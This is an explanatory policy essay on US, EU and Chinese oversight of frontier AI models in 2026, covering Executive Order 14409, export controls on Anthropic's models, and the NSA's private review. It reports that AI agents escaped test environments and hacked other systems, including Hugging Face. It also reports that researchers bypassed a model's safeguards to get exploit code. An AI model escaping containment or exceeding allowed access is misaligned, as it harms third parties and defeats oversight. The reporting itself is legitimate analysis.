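Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, an American company can release a frontier model without the government's permission. Ten days later, his administration forced Anthropic to switch off two models it had already released. Since then, American officials have run a scheme that is officially voluntary, while privately putting considerable pressure on developers. Meanwhile, the EU has gained legal powers over the same models, and China has proposed its own export controls.

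### What the order does

In section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump told officials to develop classified tests of how well models can hack, and to design a voluntary framework through which developers could show their models to the government. The director of the NSA decides which models count as covered frontier models, after consulting other officials, including the head of CISA.

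A developer that takes part can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can let the government use it for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and can help choose those partners. The 30-day limit applies to the time before the partners get the model, although press accounts often describe it as the time before public release. The partners get the model before the public does, but Trump set no minimum for how much earlier.

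Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or advance approval of new models. Officials keep any powers they have under other laws, and those powers soon became important.

Trump also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, with help from the NSA and CISA. It was to keep groups from searching the same software, confirm the flaws those groups found, and decide which to repair first. Companies take part voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the work had to be funded from existing budgets, and that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for it.

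The draft that Trump refused to sign in May was nearly the same document. PPC Land (2026) reports that it was also voluntary and contained the same clause against licensing. The main difference was that it let the government have a model for up to 90 days. Critics feared that this would delay products, or keep companies from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests, as Britain does. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured voluntary vetting, so the opposition that stopped the draft did not come from two of the companies with the most to lose from a delay.

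### Did officials meet the deadlines?

The clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities was due on 2 July. The White House announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but mostly can't order anyone to make them, and at the launch officials had not said which agency would run it from day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). In August, CISA and the Treasury added a tool that screens incoming reports and removes duplicates, ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) reports. The tool should help overloaded maintainers, but someone still has to write and install the patches.

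The classified tests and the voluntary framework were due on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said the framework had been "complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). But people who attended a meeting about the framework on 4 August were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details, according to 高 (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. No public evidence shows whether officials finished the classified tests on time.

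The framework is not classified, but the White House was still keeping the text private on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with a detailed log of everyone who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. This makes the tests more accurate, since an early version can be weaker than the one the public gets, but it leaves less time to fix any problems found.

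The framework does not cover open-weight models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) notes that these include the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Including them might not have helped, because a voluntary scheme depends on companies wanting to be on good terms with the American government. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two of the Chinese models. Officials nevertheless told the industry in August that they were considering extending it to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

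### The controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter on the afternoon of 12 June from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, barring it from giving either model to any foreign national anywhere without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties.

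The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

*U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Lutnick did not explain what the models would enable those officials to do. The administration later said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised concerns.

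Anthropic disagreed publicly the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaws minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without a bypass. The company later reported that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but Amazon and the government both had the report and could have contradicted it. Even if the first bypass was harmless, the next one may not be, and Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a way around all of a model's safeguards.

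Lutnick relaxed the controls in two stages. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to let its foreign employees use it, but he kept the controls on Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he also reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

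By then Anthropic had built a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also refused more harmless programming requests. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for official tests. The government therefore got from Anthropic much of what the voluntary framework was supposed to provide, a month before the framework was due.

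OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. At the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, DW reports. Officials approved those partners one by one, according to 高. OpenAI said such reviews were not sustainable.

### Was the order to Anthropic lawful?

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department tell a company it needs a licence because an export might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. Just Security notes that the department has fairly regularly sent similar letters to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China. His action was the first known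 use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Using a model may not legally count as an export. Someone who carried the model's weights abroad would probably be exporting it, but a person who uses Fable 5 from Toronto receives only answers, not the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the technology. The Commerce Department advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it doesn't already have that power.

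The government's best argument concerns distillation, in which a foreign laboratory asks a model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese companies do this. If enough answers amount to a copy of the model, giving foreigners access to it starts to look like an export. The Harvard essay replies that an expert can also laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the finished product, yet the rules do not treat showing a foreigner that product as an export of the source code.

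The military intelligence rule also applies to particular countries, while Lutnick's ban covered Canadians as well as Russians. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never decide the point. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July the department's export control chief told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to.

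The administration and Anthropic were already in dispute. PPC Land reports that in February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after it refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. No public evidence shows that this motivated Lutnick, and the government also pressured OpenAI two weeks later. But when an official can shut down a product overnight by confidential letter, people will suspect retaliation even if there is none.

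### What allies learned

Axios wrote that allies around the world had their cyber capabilities "stunted by the loss" of the two models. Anthropic had announced Glasswing's expansion to more than 15 countries ten days before the ban. American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, but on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government on wider access for its international partners.

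Allies argued from this that a country that defends its hospitals with an American model depends on access it does not control. An American official can cut off that access in an afternoon without accusing the country of anything. The title of Woodward and Rogoyski's August paper on export controls, *Sovereign by necessity*, summarizes the conclusion.

The decision probably did little practical damage. Fable 5 had been available for three days, too short for anyone to have built their defences around it, and older Claude models and GPT-5.5 still worked. But the same decision would do far more harm in a few years if defenders come to depend on such models as much as their makers hope.

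Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether foreign governments can be "trusted partners" under the August framework. Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which summarises CNBC reporting, reports that the White House might also get a decisive say over which companies receive early access, in which case Anthropic could admit only approved partners to Glasswing. Allies that want a model nobody can switch off can already download a Chinese one, which is not what Lutnick wanted.

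### What the NSA does in private

On 6 December VandeHei reported in Axios that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and sometimes delays their release. He wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models", but did not name them or give the reasons. He compared this oversight to a secret regulatory regime, though he approved of it.

This is hard to reconcile with the wording of the order, which rules out advance approval. It also conflicts with a White House official's statement to CNBC in July that the government neither approves nor rejects releases and that companies decide when and how widely to release their models.

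Both accounts could be accurate in a narrow sense. "Pulled back" may refer partly to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the publicly known cases. "Rejected" may mean that officials objected to a model and its developer complied, which would be legally voluntary. But a developer that has seen Lutnick shut down a competitor's product will find it hard to ignore an objection. Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst quoted by 高, calls the arrangement "soft compliance", in which a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model is a risk.

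Developers also have a commercial reason to cooperate, because the NSA is a potential customer. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models", partly for its own work, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). He would not confirm whether any company had yet given it an unreleased model. VandeHei's article is a single report based on unnamed sources, but it fits the events of June. The government has therefore probably blocked or delayed some models, although outsiders cannot say how many or whether it was right.

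### Europe and China

The EU has had stronger formal powers since 2 August 2026. The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their suppliers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The Commission does not approve models before release. It acts under a published law, so a company that objects can argue from the law's text in court, whereas Anthropic had no such text in June.

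The Commission may soon use these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month because both companies' agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission can act on a model when it is sold to Europeans but not when its developer is testing it. Restricting a model would also mainly stop Europeans from using it, while someone in another country could still use it to attack a European hospital.

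On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but lets foreigners keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. This would protect the technology while letting Chinese companies keep their foreign customers. In June, by contrast, Lutnick cut off foreigners who only wanted to use a model over the internet.

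The draft exempts technology that is already public, so models such as Kimi K3 would stay available. Future open-weight releases could need a licence, though the ministry promises a simplified procedure. The Chinese government is best placed to slow the spread of Chinese open-weight models, but it has shown little wish to do so.

### What each tool can achieve

| Measure | Compulsory? | Open-weight models | Models used only inside a company |
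|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Outside the framework | Only if the developer submits them |
| Lutnick's June letter | Yes | No effect on public copies | Barred foreign staff from using them |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Within the law, but nobody can recall copies | Disputed |
| China's draft | Yes, once final | Exempt if already public | No effect at home |

Early testing gives the developer time to strengthen a model's safeguards. Anthropic needed about two weeks to build the filter that satisfied Lutnick, so 30 days should be enough for similar repairs, but it is a short time for repairing the world's software. Suppose the government found a flaw on the first day and passed it on, a patch was ready at once, and the number of unpatched organisations halved every 43 days, the median time for a full fix in Verizon's study. After 30 days, 38 per cent of organisations would have installed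 the patch. After the 90 days in the May draft, 77 per cent would have. Reaching 90 per cent would take 143 days, about as long as open-weight models take to catch up. The real shares would be lower, because writing a patch takes time and many organisations never install it. By this measure, Trump gave up a lot when he accepted a shorter window, and Anthropic did more for defenders by withholding Mythos Preview from the public in April than his order could.

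Tests before release also don't cover models that a company uses only internally. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. In September the White House tried to address this with a voluntary accord with leading companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control, from monitoring models during training to an independent committee of each company's board. At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the NSA, CISA and the standards agency NIST have also published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training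 and testing. These measures address the right problem, but the companies choose and pay the auditors, and nobody has announced a penalty for missing a deadline.

Export controls act faster than anything else in the table. That speed might justify the harm they do if a company were about to release a model far more dangerous than any other and would not listen to the government. In June they mainly hurt people who were not a threat. A British security team lost its best tool, while a Chinese spy could still use the Chinese model that Anthropic said could do the same work. The US government also cannot use export controls to withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

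Secrecy has advantages. If the government published its tests, developers could train models to pass them, and a list of what a model failed to refuse would help criminals. But in June the White House went well beyond hiding the tests. Officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's civilian testing unit, to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Outsiders could question Lutnick's decision only because Anthropic announced it and someone leaked the letter. If the NSA rejected a model on equally thin evidence and the developer kept quiet, no outsider would find the mistake. The Congressional Research Service adds that collecting sensitive details of many companies' models makes a government a target for spies.

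### Too little law or too much?

Anthropic wants binding rules, even after its experience in June. It says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Large companies can afford to comply more easily than small ones, so Anthropic might also gain from such rules. Five Democratic senators asked the White House to replace its changing instructions with public rules made by Congress. OpenAI reportedly wants one national standard that overrides state laws, while Anthropic would keep the state laws unless Congress passes something at least as strong.

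Others oppose such rules. A person familiar with the collapse of the May signing told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). David Sacks has warned that an overzealous testing process would slow model releases, no matter who ran it. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have argued against early restrictions on open-weight models because, they say, these models increase competition and help defenders.

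Their strongest point is that American rules bind only companies that obey American law. If testing delayed American models by six months and Chinese open-weight models kept improving, attackers would lose little and defenders might lose a lot. This is a good argument against long delays but a weaker one against a 30-day test, which is much shorter than the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones.

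Some of the sharpest criticism of the current system comes from opponents of regulation. In Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said Trump's team was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that he expected to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden. The Democratic senators want more regulation than Thierer does, but make much the same complaint about unwritten rules. Congress could address part of this complaint without revealing the tests. It could require officials to disclose which models they have blocked and under what law, set a deadline for their decisions, and give developers a right of appeal.
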